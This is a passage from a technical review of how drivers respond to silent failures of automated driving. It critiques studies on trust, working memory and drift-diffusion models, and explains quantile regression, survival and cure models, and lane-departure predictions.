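Trust can change quickly, although carmakers and researchers often treat it as a trait. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers used a simulated Level 3 system that failed during the third drive. Their trust dropped at once and then recovered fully. A questionnaire from before the drive would have missed both changes. In a hierarchical model, this kind of trust belongs with the variation within a driver.

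In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had fifty drivers aged 19 to 39 watch a simulated Level 3 car begin to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The failures occurred with and without a visual warning, in light and heavy traffic. Drivers' trust in automated driving fell between the start and the end of the session. Whether a warning appeared had the largest effect on how much they trusted the system during the session.

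Two other studies disagree about how much a failure affects trust. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), 26 drivers experienced a failure of the cruise control. Afterwards they understood the system's limits better but trusted it as much as before. *Under pressure* compared an obvious failure, a simulated ransomware attack, with a silent failure of the turn signals, and found that the obvious one reduced trust more. The turn signal failure put nobody in immediate danger, so that result may not apply well to a car drifting out of its lane.

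All of this describes how a failure affects trust, but modelling latency requires knowing how much a given level of trust slows the next response. There is very little evidence on this for silent failures. If trusting drivers do want more evidence before they overrule the car, trust would lengthen latency most in mild failures, where evidence builds up slowly.

### Working memory

Schnebelen and colleagues gave 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 a battery of mental tests and one critical takeover each. The drivers had been reading a scrolling text while a Level 3 car drove at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the reading stopped, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle 8 seconds away, and the automated car asked the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the other lane. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 did not.

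The best model used five measures and correctly predicted whether a driver would collide in 70.8% of cases. Always guessing "no collision" would have been right in 56%. The strongest predictor was a test of spatial memory, in which people reproduce a sequence of squares. Remembering two more squares multiplied the odds of avoiding a collision by about 1.57, which would raise a driver's chance from 56% to about 66%. Better hand-eye coordination and a higher annual mileage also helped.

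Drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping a planned action collided more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers had shut out the road more completely while reading.

The 70.8% is probably too high. The researchers tried all 32,767 combinations of 15 measures and kept the one that did best on the same 113 people. They then shuffled the data 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well. But they shuffled only the five chosen measures and did not repeat the search, so this check does not account for the luck in picking the best of so many combinations. Taken one at a time, only spatial memory and the stopping test distinguished the two groups, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

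This result does not apply directly to silent failures, for two reasons. First, the outcome was a collision, and a driver can respond quickly and still collide by steering in front of a faster car. Second, remembering where the other cars are helps a driver choose a manoeuvre but is much less useful for noticing that the car has stopped following a bend. The steering experiment does link working memory to detection, since a memory task slowed the drivers, but it did not measure each driver's working memory capacity.

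### Expecting a failure

Expectation probably matters more than any of these traits. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate from the meta-analysis by Zhang and others that drivers facing an unpredictable takeover request respond about 1 second later than drivers who have experienced one before. That is more than twice the standard deviation between drivers at a 4-second budget, so the difference between a typical driver and a rather slow one is smaller than the difference between a driver's first takeover and a later one.

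The estimate comes from requested takeovers. In silent failures, drivers in the braking experiment responded faster to the second failure than to the first, and Louw and colleagues found a similar improvement from the first steering failure to the third. Drivers in both experiments knew they were in a study of automation, so even the first failure was not a complete surprise. The delay in a real silent failure could be longer than a second, since a driver who doesn't expect a failure may also watch less closely. It could be shorter in a severe failure, where the car's error quickly becomes obvious.

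First failures are also hard to model. With one response per driver, a hierarchical model cannot distinguish a slow driver from a driver who was slow that time, because the variances between and within drivers, T² and s², appear only as a sum. Repeating the failure separates them, but by then the driver expects it. The population distribution in the steering model therefore describes people who had experienced dozens of failures within the hour. Schnebelen and colleagues instead gave each of many drivers one surprising event, so they could not measure variation within a driver.

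### Assigning traits to parts of the decision

The studies so far test whether a trait changes the response. Sheng and colleagues try to explain how, using a drift–diffusion model, an accumulation model that describes response time with three parameters. The drift rate is how fast evidence accumulates, like the gain multiplied by the looming signal in the braking model. The decision boundary is the amount of evidence the driver needs before responding. Non-decision time, which the braking equation left out, is the time taken to perceive the signal and move the hands or feet.

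The 64 drivers, all in China, were half novices and half experienced. Before driving, half of each group read that their car's system had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and the other half read nine. The system was identical, so only the drivers' belief in its reliability differed. Each driver then received eight takeover requests, always 150 metres before roadworks. The trials combined two speeds (40 and 100 km/h), two streetlight spacings, which change how fast the scene seems to flow past, and day or night.

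Sheng and colleagues used earlier theory to decide which model parameter each factor could affect. Speed, streetlights and lighting could change only the drift rate, driving experience only the boundary, and the driver's belief about the system's reliability only the non-decision time. In the fitted model, experienced drivers have a higher boundary, so they respond later. Drivers who think the system is reliable have a non-decision time about 0.34 seconds longer, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as reduced readiness to act. Because these assignments were fixed in advance, the results show how large each effect is if the assignments are right, but not whether they are right.

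They compared eight versions of the model by the average absolute error in predicted takeover time.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| No factors | 0.251 s |
| Factors entered directly, all in the drift rate | 0.235 s |
| Factors entered directly, each in its assigned part | 0.124 s |
| Two-stage, environment only | 0.161 s |
| Two-stage, experience only | 0.194 s |
| Two-stage, reliability only | 0.222 s |
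| Two-stage, all factors in the drift rate | 0.216 s |
| Two-stage, each factor in its assigned part | 0.076 s |

The model worked better with the factors spread over three parameters than with all of them in the drift rate. But no version swapped the factors between parameters, for example by letting reliability change the boundary and experience change the non-decision time, so a model with factors assigned to the wrong parameters might have fitted just as well.

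The "two-stage" versions first fit a regression that predicts how risky each driver found each trial, then use its weights for speed, streetlights and lighting in the drift rate. None of these three factors had a significant effect on perceived risk (p = 0.10, 0.18 and 0.36). The only significant factor was driving experience, with experienced drivers reporting less risk.

Sheng and colleagues say the weights capture how differently individual drivers judge the environment, but the regression gives every driver the same weights and lets only their general level of perceived risk vary. Multiplying a factor by the same number for every driver just rescales its coefficient in the next stage. As described, the best version is therefore almost the same model as the one with factors entered directly, and it is hard to see why its error would be 0.076 seconds instead of 0.124.

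Sheng and colleagues report that denser streetlights speed up the accumulation, but the first-stage weight for denser streetlights is negative and the second-stage coefficient is positive, so together they should slow it.

The errors reported for the drift–diffusion model look too small. Three machine-learning models with the same five factors had an average error of about 0.7 seconds on individual takeover times. The simplest drift–diffusion version, which predicts one time for every takeover, supposedly had an error of only 0.25 seconds. A single fixed prediction should not be nearly three times as accurate as models that use speed, lighting and driver experience. Sheng and colleagues state that they scored both kinds of model on individual takeovers, without averaging over drivers or conditions. They tested the machine-learning models on takeovers left out of the fitting, which tends to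 raise the error, but hardly by that much. This unexplained gap makes the table weak evidence of how well the drift–diffusion model predicts one driver's response.

The shorter time budget in the faster trials is also a simpler explanation for the effect of speed. A car 150 metres from the roadworks reaches them in 5.4 seconds at 100 km/h and in 13.5 seconds at 40 km/h, and having less time by itself makes drivers respond sooner.

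Even if the assignment is correct for requested takeovers, it may not hold for silent failures. After an alert, a belief that the system is reliable can do little except make the driver less ready to move. Without an alert, expecting the car to brake can lead the driver to discount the looming that a working system would produce, as in the braking model, or to wait for more of it. Reliability would then affect the drift rate or the boundary, and its effect would grow as the failure became milder, whereas a longer non-decision time adds the same delay to every response.

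## Slow responses and drivers who never respond

Crashes come mostly from the slowest responses, which an average response time can obscure. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h fails to detect a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, which leaves the driver 5 seconds. A driver who responds after t seconds has to brake at 15/(5 − t) m/s² to stop in time. The required braking is 3.75 m/s² after one second, 5 after two and 7.5 after three. After four seconds it is 15, about twice what most cars can manage on a dry road. If ten drivers all respond after 2 seconds, they all stop. If eight respond after 1.5 seconds and two after 4, the average is still 2 seconds, but the two slow drivers crash.

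Real response times can vary far more than this. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) summarises an experiment in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request.

### Quantile regression

The steering model of Mole and colleagues describes slow responses through an equation for the spread, and assumes a bell curve around the mean. Quantile regression models the slow responses directly and does not assume a shape. The 85th percentile of latency is the value that 85% of responses do not exceed, and it gets its own equation:

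85th percentile = c0 + cF·F + cX·X

As before, F is the time budget and X is 1 when some factor is present. If the factor delays every response equally, cX is the same at every percentile. If it mainly delays the slow responses, cX is larger at the 85th percentile than at the median.

Ordinary regression finds its coefficients by minimising squared errors, which leads to the mean. Quantile regression uses a lopsided penalty instead. For a percentile q, written as a fraction, and an error u (the observed latency minus the predicted one):

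penalty = q·u if the response came later than predicted

penalty = (1 − q)·|u| if it came earlier

When q is 0.85, a response one second later than predicted adds 0.85 to the loss, and a response one second earlier adds 0.15. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are below the prediction and 20 are above it. Raising the prediction by 0.01 seconds reduces the loss by 20 × 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.17 for the later responses and increases it by 80 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.12 for the earlier ones, so the higher prediction is better. Raising the prediction stops helping once 85 responses are below it. When q is 0.5, late and early responses count equally, so the best prediction is the median.

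Bayesian methods need a probability for each response, so the Bayesian form turns the penalty into one:

probability density = q(1 − q)/σ × exp(−penalty/σ)

Here σ sets the scale of the errors. This is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, and the coefficients that make the data most probable under it also minimise the penalty. Real response times do not follow this distribution, which is used only to estimate the line, so the intervals it gives for the coefficients can be too narrow or too wide.

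*Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied this method to requested takeovers in a moving-base simulator. Drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet while a Level 3 system drove, until a sound and a dashboard symbol asked them to take over. The request came 3, 6 or 9 seconds before one of five events, in scenes with low or high visual demand. The analysis of 648 responses estimated the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles separately, with a different starting level for each driver.

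The conditions typically had larger effects on the 85th percentile response time than on the median. The difference was clearest when the vehicle ahead revealed a stopped car in a visually demanding scene. Across the 30 combinations of conditions, the 85th percentile was between 0.14 and 1.76 seconds longer than the mean, so a fixed allowance added to the mean would be far too large in some conditions and far too small in others. For the stopped car overall, the mean was 2.34 seconds and the 85th percentile was 3.72 seconds.

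Drivers responded sooner when visual demand was high, averaging 1.52 seconds compared with 1.88, perhaps because a busy scene seemed more urgent. The gap between the mean and 85th-percentile response times was also smaller in those scenes, and larger when drivers had more time.

Dinparastdjadid argues that estimating the 85th percentile from the mean and standard deviation can mislead, but it would have worked well for the stopped car. A normal distribution with the observed mean and standard deviation (1.27 seconds) has its 85th percentile at 3.66 seconds, almost exactly the observed value. The case for quantile regression is stronger within single conditions, where the distributions were often skewed. But each condition has only about 22 responses, so its 85th percentile depends on the three or so slowest drivers. The 85th percentile also leaves out the slowest 15% of responses. A designer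 concerned with crashes would want the 99th percentile, which needs far more data.

Before fitting the model, the researchers removed 116 of 764 observations. These were responses that came before the request, less than 0.15 seconds after it, or more than 12 seconds after it. None of the remaining responses took longer than 6.47 seconds. Because of this gap, any responses slower than 12 seconds seem to come from a separate group of drivers who did not respond to the request, rather than from the tail of the same distribution. The thesis suggests a two-part model, in which one part predicts whether the driver responds and the other predicts when.

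### Survival analysis

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their method, survival analysis, uses everyone, including people for whom the event has not yet happened. Two functions describe the latency T:

S(t) = probability that T is longer than t

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

S is the survival function, here the share of drivers who have not yet responded after t seconds. The hazard rate h is the rate at which those remaining drivers respond at time t, and f is the probability density of T. The term "hazard" comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death, but in a silent failure a high hazard rate is good because it means the remaining drivers are responding quickly.

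In a hypothetical example, ten drivers experience the same silent failure. Eight respond after 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.8 seconds. Two have not responded when the recording stops at 6 seconds, so their response times are censored.

| Seconds after the failure | Still waiting at the start | Respond in this second | Share of those waiting who respond | Share not yet responded at the end |
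|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 to 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 to 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

Dropping the two drivers gives a reassuring mean of 2.4 seconds but hides a failure rate of 20%. Counting each of them as 6 seconds raises the mean to 3.15 seconds, but this is only a lower limit, because the true mean can't be calculated without their response times. The median can still be calculated because it depends only on the order of the responses. It is 2.45 seconds with all ten drivers and 2.15 seconds without the two.

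The method also works when recordings stop at different times. If the recording of the driver who responded after 2.6 seconds had stopped at 2.5, that driver would count among those waiting until 2.5 seconds and then leave the calculation. The response at 3.4 seconds would still be one out of four, and the survival estimate at 6 seconds would become 0.5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 25%. This assumes that a censored driver was as likely to respond as the others still waiting. The assumption fails if the recording stopped because the car crashed, since the driver's slowness ended the recording.

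To include the situation and the driver, the Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard rate by the effects of each factor:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …)

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) used a version that replaces the sum in the exponent with a neural network. Its 104 participants made 304 takeovers, some on request and some by choice, and the survival analysis covered the requested ones. Drivers with experience of takeovers and automated vehicles were less likely to respond slowly, and those doing another task responded later.

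The study counts a takeover as unsafe if it took longer than 3.55 seconds, the drivers' average of 2.63 seconds multiplied by a standard correction for surprise. Because that limit is based on the drivers' average and not on the time they had, it identifies slow responses better than dangerous ones. Ansar and Farooq also left takeovers that ended in a crash out of the analysis. Survival analysis is designed to keep such cases, and leaving them out probably makes the drivers look quicker than they were.

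An accelerated failure time model takes a different route and applies the factors to the logarithm of the latency. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, used one with a Weibull distribution, for which

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^p)

where c is a time scale that depends on the factors. When p is above 1, the hazard rate rises the longer a driver has waited. In the repeated trials each driver also had a personal multiplier on the hazard rate, called a frailty, which does the job of the driver-specific coefficients in a hierarchical model.

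In one study, 30 drivers took over on request by pressing a pedal, pressing a button or turning the wheel. In the critical trial, they had 5 seconds before reaching two crashed vehicles on a bend. Each driver did this trial once, with ten drivers using each control. Takeovers took an average of 1.04 seconds with the pedals and 2.49 seconds with the button. One button user took 6.64 seconds, and everyone else took over within 5 seconds. Three button users and one driver who used the wheel crashed, so at least three drivers crashed despite taking over within 5 seconds.

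The button user who took 6.64 seconds also shows how a smooth curve can misjudge the slowest drivers. With the values fitted for the button, p = 2.64 and c = 3.2 seconds, a driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking longer than 6.64 seconds, yet one of only ten drivers took that long. Because p is above 1, the model assumes that the longer a driver has gone without responding, the more likely they are to respond in the next moment. That is a bad assumption for a driver who hasn't understood that they need to do anything.

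The sample of ten is small, and one unusual driver can appear in any experiment. Other researchers have also used survival analysis for takeover times. *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* (2025) found that an earlier takeover request lowered crash risk, and it stresses how much drivers differ.

### A probability of never responding

Ordinary survival models assume that everyone responds eventually. The steering model does too, and it could, because in that experiment every driver whose car would have left the road took over first. To allow for drivers who never respond, a model can add a separate probability, w:

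S(t) = w + (1 − w) × S0(t)

S0 is the survival function of the drivers who respond. It falls towards zero, so S levels off at w, the proportion of drivers who never respond. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because some patients will never relapse. Each recorded response contributes (1 − w) × f0(t) to the likelihood, where f0 is the density for drivers who respond. Each censored observation contributes S(t), since that driver may be slow or may never respond. Both w and S0 can depend on the situation and on the driver, and a factor can change one without changing the other.

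For the ten imagined drivers, a single lognormal curve, fitted as if the two missing responses were merely late, predicts that 14% of drivers will take longer than 6 seconds to respond and 3% longer than 10. A model with the extra term w close to 0.2 predicts that about 20% will not have responded by either time. The two fit equally well by AIC, which penalises the extra parameter. They differ mainly in what they predict after 6 seconds, and we can't tell which is right from ten drivers recorded for only 6 seconds. Separating slow drivers from those who never respond takes more drivers and a recording long enough to show the curve levelling off.

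In a real failure, observation often ends when the car reaches the hazard. If the car crashes after 5 seconds, a driver who would have responded after 7 seconds looks the same as one who would never have responded. The difference doesn't affect the crash count, but it matters when a model has to predict a failure with a longer time budget, in which the first driver would be safe and the second would not.

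### Drivers who watched the hazard and crashed

The clearest evidence of non-response comes from three test-track experiments in Sweden, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. In two of the experiments, the vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary object, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

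Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers and timed each driver's actions. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h. Participants believed it was automated, but a safety driver hidden in the back seat was driving. The object was an inflatable car or a garbage bag. Drivers could first see it from about 206 metres, 11 seconds away. The vehicle ahead then hid it, and it came fully into view again about 2.5 seconds before the car reached it. The car neither braked nor warned the driver.

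The researchers had told drivers beforehand that the system could miss objects in the lane and that they had to intervene. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore call a missed object a declared limitation and keep the term silent failure for malfunctions. For the driver the two are the same, because the car gives no alert and keeps going.

All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Every driver who avoided the object steered. Of the 21 who crashed, only 67% had a hand on the wheel by the time of impact, 52% (about 11 drivers) had begun to steer, but too late, and none had braked. The other 10 or so, 13% of everyone tested, neither steered nor braked.

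| Group | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Free to take hands off | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| Object was a car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Object was a bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Having hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to the share of crashes or to when drivers steered. Trust was linked to a very large difference, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just driven into a garbage bag may well have concluded that they must have trusted the car too much. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not a cause.

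Drivers who crashed had also behaved differently earlier in the drive. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Emma Tivesten and others studied 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing: looking little at the road ahead, staring at its centre, and reacting slowly to attention reminders. Looking little at the road was the most common, appearing in 70% of those who crashed. The reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road, but evidently did not always make them understand what they had to do.

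### Too slow or mistaken

If these drivers were simply slow, they all would have acted given more time, and a response-time distribution with a long enough tail can account for them. But if they believed that the car would avoid the object, more time would not have helped until something changed their minds, and the model must include a separate group of drivers who are waiting for the car to act.

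The evidence accumulation model can account for the late responses. When a car approaches a stationary object at constant speed, the model again predicts that the driver acts once the gap has shrunk to exp(−1/k) of its original length, where k is the gain. If the object comes into full view 2.5 seconds away, the model predicts a response with 2.0 seconds left using the braking experiment's gain for ordinary cruise control (4.8), and with 1.3 seconds left using its gain after a failure (1.6). On the test track, the median low-trust driver steered with 1.9 seconds left and the median high-trust driver with 1.1. This agreement is closer than one should expect, because the gains came from braking behind a slowing van.

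The same equation cannot easily explain the ten drivers who did nothing. As the gap closes, looming grows without limit, so the evidence passes any threshold before impact. If moving the hands takes about 0.3 seconds, a driver who has not acted at impact must have a gain below 0.5, less than a third of the value fitted to drivers after a failure. Noise of the size fitted to the braking data could not prevent the response either. Either gains differ enormously between drivers, or some drivers were not counting the looming as evidence.

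In the expected-looming account, a driver who wrongly believes the car will steer round the object at the last moment expects the object's image to keep growing until then. The expected looming equals the actual looming, so the evidence stays at zero while the car closes in. According to a 2018 analysis by Gustavsson and others, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. Hindsight may have biased these answers, as it may have biased the trust ratings.

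The videos offer some support that does not rely on what drivers said. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at nearly the same time, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. Among drivers with their hands off the wheel, those with high trust then put their hands on it later (1.2 seconds before the object, compared with 2.4 for low trust). The two groups also differed in when they steered. So they noticed the object about equally early but drew different conclusions. Among high-trust drivers, though, those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who did not (p = 0.028, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers set because they ran several tests). Some of the crashes may therefore have begun with slow noticing.

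Comparing types of object gives mixed evidence on whether drivers respond to looming. The inflatable car is much larger than a bag and looms more, and drivers showed surprise 2 seconds earlier when they met it. In the experiment that used both objects, 29 of 30 drivers steered when they met the car and 25 of 30 when they met the bag, as expected if drivers respond to looming. But they did not steer significantly earlier for the car, and the share of crashes was the same for both objects.

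Pipkorn and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which combines slowness with belief. A supervising driver may follow the general situation without predicting, from moment to moment, how the view ahead should change. This driver has no expectation that the looming could violate, and must form one before responding. Some drivers may do this too late to avoid the crash, or not at all before impact.

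In a model based on belief, w must depend on what drivers expect. On the test track, about 10 of the 46 high-trust drivers (22%) never acted, compared with none of the other 30. The model also needs a rule for how drivers give up a belief, for example when the car passes the point at which they think it must brake. The two readings predict different results if drivers have more time. Crashes among slow drivers should become rare, while the share of drivers who wait for the car to act should fall much less. Repeating the experiment with the object visible for, say, 2.5, 5 and 8 seconds would test this.

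A takeover request should help in either case. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second track experiment in which the car asked drivers to resume control shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver did so, and none crashed. The request may have corrected a wrong belief or just started the response earlier. Unlike in the first experiment, these drivers did not have to supervise the system, so comparing the two experiments cannot separate the effect of the request from the effects of the other changes.

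### A fault that gives little reason to act

Not responding can also be reasonable. In the simulator experiment in *Under pressure*, the failed turn signals were a silent fault in the strict sense. While participants did a word search on paper, the car overtook another vehicle on a motorway without showing its signals on the central screen or the instrument panel. It drove correctly throughout and issued no takeover request.

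Of the 32 drivers the simulator recorded in this condition, six took control and 26 (81%) did not. Only one of the six had noticed the missing signals. The others may have been uneasy about the overtaking itself, although nobody took over when the signals worked. After the simulated ransomware attack, which filled the screen with a demand for money, 9 of 33 drivers took over, and one of them crashed about 4 seconds later.

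A survival model fitted to the turn-signal data would estimate that four fifths of drivers never respond. Using only the responses would give a latency based on six people, five of whom were reacting to something else. Neither figure would be of much use for predicting how drivers respond when the car leaves its lane, because drift and looming provide evidence that builds up by itself, unlike a missing light on a screen. The probability of never responding therefore depends on both the driver and the failure, and an estimate from one kind of failure cannot be used for another.

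## Predicting lane departures and checking the models against road data

### From safety margins to lane departures

The steering model predicts how much time, or margin, a driver has left on taking over. Mole and colleagues used it to estimate how often the car would leave its lane. For each simulated driver, they drew coefficients from the population distribution, calculated the average and spread of the driver's margins for a given time budget, and found the share of margins too small for the car to stay in its lane. They averaged this share over many simulated drivers to get the predicted probability of a departure.

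A negative margin means the car has already left the lane when the driver acts. But a driver who takes over a tenth of a second before the edge will cross it too, because steering takes time to work. The researchers therefore counted every margin below 0.5 seconds as a departure. They based this point of no return on their experiment, where the smallest margin from which a driver stayed on the road was 0.46 seconds. The figure is rough, because in the nine trials where drivers took over before reaching the edge but still ran off the road, the margins ranged from 0.25 to 0.9 seconds, and five were above 0.46.

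For a failure with a time budget of 2 seconds, the model predicts that drivers who are only supervising will leave the lane 1.3% of the time, and drivers doing the memory task 4.4%. The upper ends of the two-standard-deviation ranges are 3.8% and 10.2%. For budgets longer than 4 seconds, the predictions fall to about 0.5% and 1.5%. These are probabilities per failure, so converting them into departures per mile requires knowing how often such failures happen.

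With a 2-second budget and no memory task, the average driver would hardly ever leave the lane. This driver's margins have a mean of 1.05 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.16 seconds. The point of no return is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, and only 0.04% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The predicted rate of lane departures for the whole population is about 30 times higher, so most of the risk comes from variation among drivers. The table shows the effect of changing only the slope bF, the extra margin a driver keeps for each extra second of budget.

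| Driver's slope | Average margin at a 2 s budget | Share of failures ending in a departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (one standard deviation high) | 1.25 s | under 0.001% |
| 0.36 (average) | 1.05 s | 0.04% |
| 0.26 (one standard deviation low) | 0.85 s | 1.7% |
| 0.16 (two standard deviations low) | 0.65 s | 18% |

About one driver in 44 has a slope of 0.16 or less. A margin of 0.65 seconds is still enough to stay in the lane, so a driver with a slope of 0.16 leaves it only when responding more slowly than usual. Most predicted departures therefore occur when a slow driver also responds more slowly than usual.

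The predicted departure rate also depends on how the coefficients vary together. If starting levels and slopes varied independently, the published standard deviations would give a rate of about 4% instead of 1.3%. In the fitted model, drivers with a low starting level probably tend to have a steeper slope, which brings their margins closer to everyone else's. Nineteen drivers are not many for estimating this tendency, so the predicted rate is uncertain.

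### How much time a bend leaves

To relate the predictions to real roads, Mole and colleagues considered cars that stop turning in a bend and run straight on. To follow a bend of radius R at speed v, a car must accelerate sideways at v²/R. Without that acceleration, the lane curves away from the car by about ½(v²/R)t² in t seconds. If the car starts in the middle of the lane, a distance d from the line, it reaches the line when this drift equals d. Solving for the time gives

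time budget = √(2Rd) / v

A standard British lane is 3.65 metres wide, so d is half that, 1.825 metres. On a single-carriageway road with a radius of 500 metres, the car travels √(2 × 500 × 1.825) = 42.7 metres before reaching the line, which takes 1.6 seconds at 60 mph (26.8 m/s). On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, it travels 85.4 metres, which takes 2.7 seconds at 70 mph (31.3 m/s). Both results match the published ones, although the paper's caption misprints the motorway speed as 26.82 m/s, which would give 3.2 seconds.

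The formula also roughly predicts the time to reach the edge in the experiment's most severe failure. With a radius of 80 metres, 1.5 metres to the edge and a speed of 8 m/s, it gives 1.94 seconds, compared with the reported 2.23 seconds. The researchers phased the error in over half a second, which explains about 0.25 seconds of the difference.

The formula treats the car as a point, so a real car reaches the line sooner. The outer wheels of a car 1.8 metres wide reach it after a drift of only 0.925 metres, which takes 1.1 seconds on the rural bend and 1.9 on the motorway. With a time budget of 1.1 seconds, the steering equation predicts that the average driver would respond within 0.4 seconds, which is hard to believe because the driver must first notice the drift. The budgets of 1.6 and 2 seconds used in the predictions are also below 2.23 seconds, the shortest in the experiment, so those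 predictions assume that the straight line continues to hold below the tested range.

Half a second also looks optimistic as the latest point at which a driver can recover at these speeds. On the rural bend, a driver who takes over with half a second left is drifting across the lane at 1.6 m/s, with just under a metre to go. If the steering has no effect for the first 0.3 seconds, keeping even the centre of the car inside the line would take about 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration, most of the grip available on a dry road.

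### What an added delay does

The drivers in the experiment expected failures, so Mole and colleagues also modelled what would happen if drivers responded one second later. That is roughly how much longer drivers take to respond to a first, unexpected takeover request. They raised the point of no return by the same amount. If a driver needs 0.5 seconds to stay in the lane, every predicted margin below 1.5 seconds then counts as a departure. With the delay, the model predicts departures in more than 75% of failures on both bends.

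The same calculation for the average driver, without the memory task, shows why the increase is so abrupt. This driver's margins centre on 1.30 seconds on the motorway bend (standard deviation 0.22) and 0.91 seconds on the rural bend (standard deviation 0.13).

| Added delay | Smallest safe margin | Departures, motorway bend (2.7 s) | Departures, rural bend (1.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 0.01% | 0.1% |
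| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 8% | 76% |
| 1 s | 1.5 s | 82% | almost 100% |

Without a delay, the point of no return lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any responses. Each extra tenth of a second of delay moves it towards the middle, where most responses are. Once the point of no return has passed the average margin, differences between drivers have the opposite effect and lower the overall departure rate, because quick drivers can still stay in the lane.

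A full second may be too much for such severe failures, because drivers respond faster when they have less time, but other evidence suggests it is not far off. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) cites a review in which drivers of manual cars took about 1 second to respond to sudden events, and drivers using cruise control or steering assistance took another 1.1 to 1.5 seconds when the automation suddenly failed. The total of 2.1 to 2.5 seconds is 0.7 to 1.1 seconds longer than the 1.4 seconds the steering model gives the average driver on the motorway bend. The comparison is loose because the reviewed studies differ in urgency.

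Some delay comes from where drivers keep their hands. In the curve experiment of Paula and colleagues, almost all drivers had their hands off the wheel, and they took 0.44 seconds on average to go from first moving their hands to steering. The drivers in the steering experiment already had their hands on the wheel. Adding 0.44 seconds to the average driver's response on the motorway bend would raise the share of departures from 0.01% to about 5%.

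### Whether the predictions are a lower bound

Mole and colleagues call their predictions a best case and a lower bound on the real risk. This seems reasonable for severe failures, because the drivers they tested watched an empty road and had practised on many failures, whereas real drivers meet a first failure unprepared.

Experiments with less practised drivers have found more lane departures. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, drivers left their lane in 8% of silent failures when they were only reading road signs and 19% when they were also using the touchscreen, assuming no failure caused more than one excursion. Those drivers also expected the automation to fail, though each experienced only 12 failures.

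In Paula and colleagues' experiment, the car first drove 8.7 kilometres without a fault, and oncoming traffic kept drivers attentive. All 31 drivers who had the system on in the bend still waited until the car was crossing the centre line to take over. No driver in the steering experiment took over that late, but the failures differed. Paula and colleagues' car kept turning, though not sharply enough, so drivers could feel no sudden change. A car that stops turning loses its sideways acceleration at once, about 1.4 m/s² on the rural bend, and a driver would probably feel that before seeing the car drift.

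That difference points to the main weakness in the lower-bound claim, which is that the model could overestimate how long an attentive driver with their hands on the wheel takes to respond to a failure they can feel. The simulator in the steering experiment had no motion or engine sound, and Mole and colleagues acknowledge that either might have alerted drivers sooner. Drivers in a simulator are also in no danger, so they may react less urgently.

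The steering model also assumes that every driver eventually responds, but some drivers in the test-track experiments of Victor and colleagues never did. Its normal distribution of margins cannot represent these drivers, so the model predicts too few lane departures. This omission may matter more than any feature of the simulator.

The lower-bound claim is much weaker for mild failures. The predicted departure rate stops falling as the time budget grows, because in the model the spread of a driver's response times grows almost in proportion to the budget, along with the average margin. The model predicts a departure in about one failure in 200 even when the car takes ten seconds to reach the edge and the driver is watching the road.

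For the driver with a slope of 0.16 and a budget of 10 seconds, the fitted equation gives a standard deviation of 0.77 seconds and a departure rate of about 3%. If the standard deviation stopped growing at its 5-second value of 0.40 seconds, the rate would be about 0.02%. The prediction of about 0.5% for gradual failures therefore depends partly on the chosen equation, and the true rate for a driver who is paying attention could be far lower.

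### Simulators and real cars

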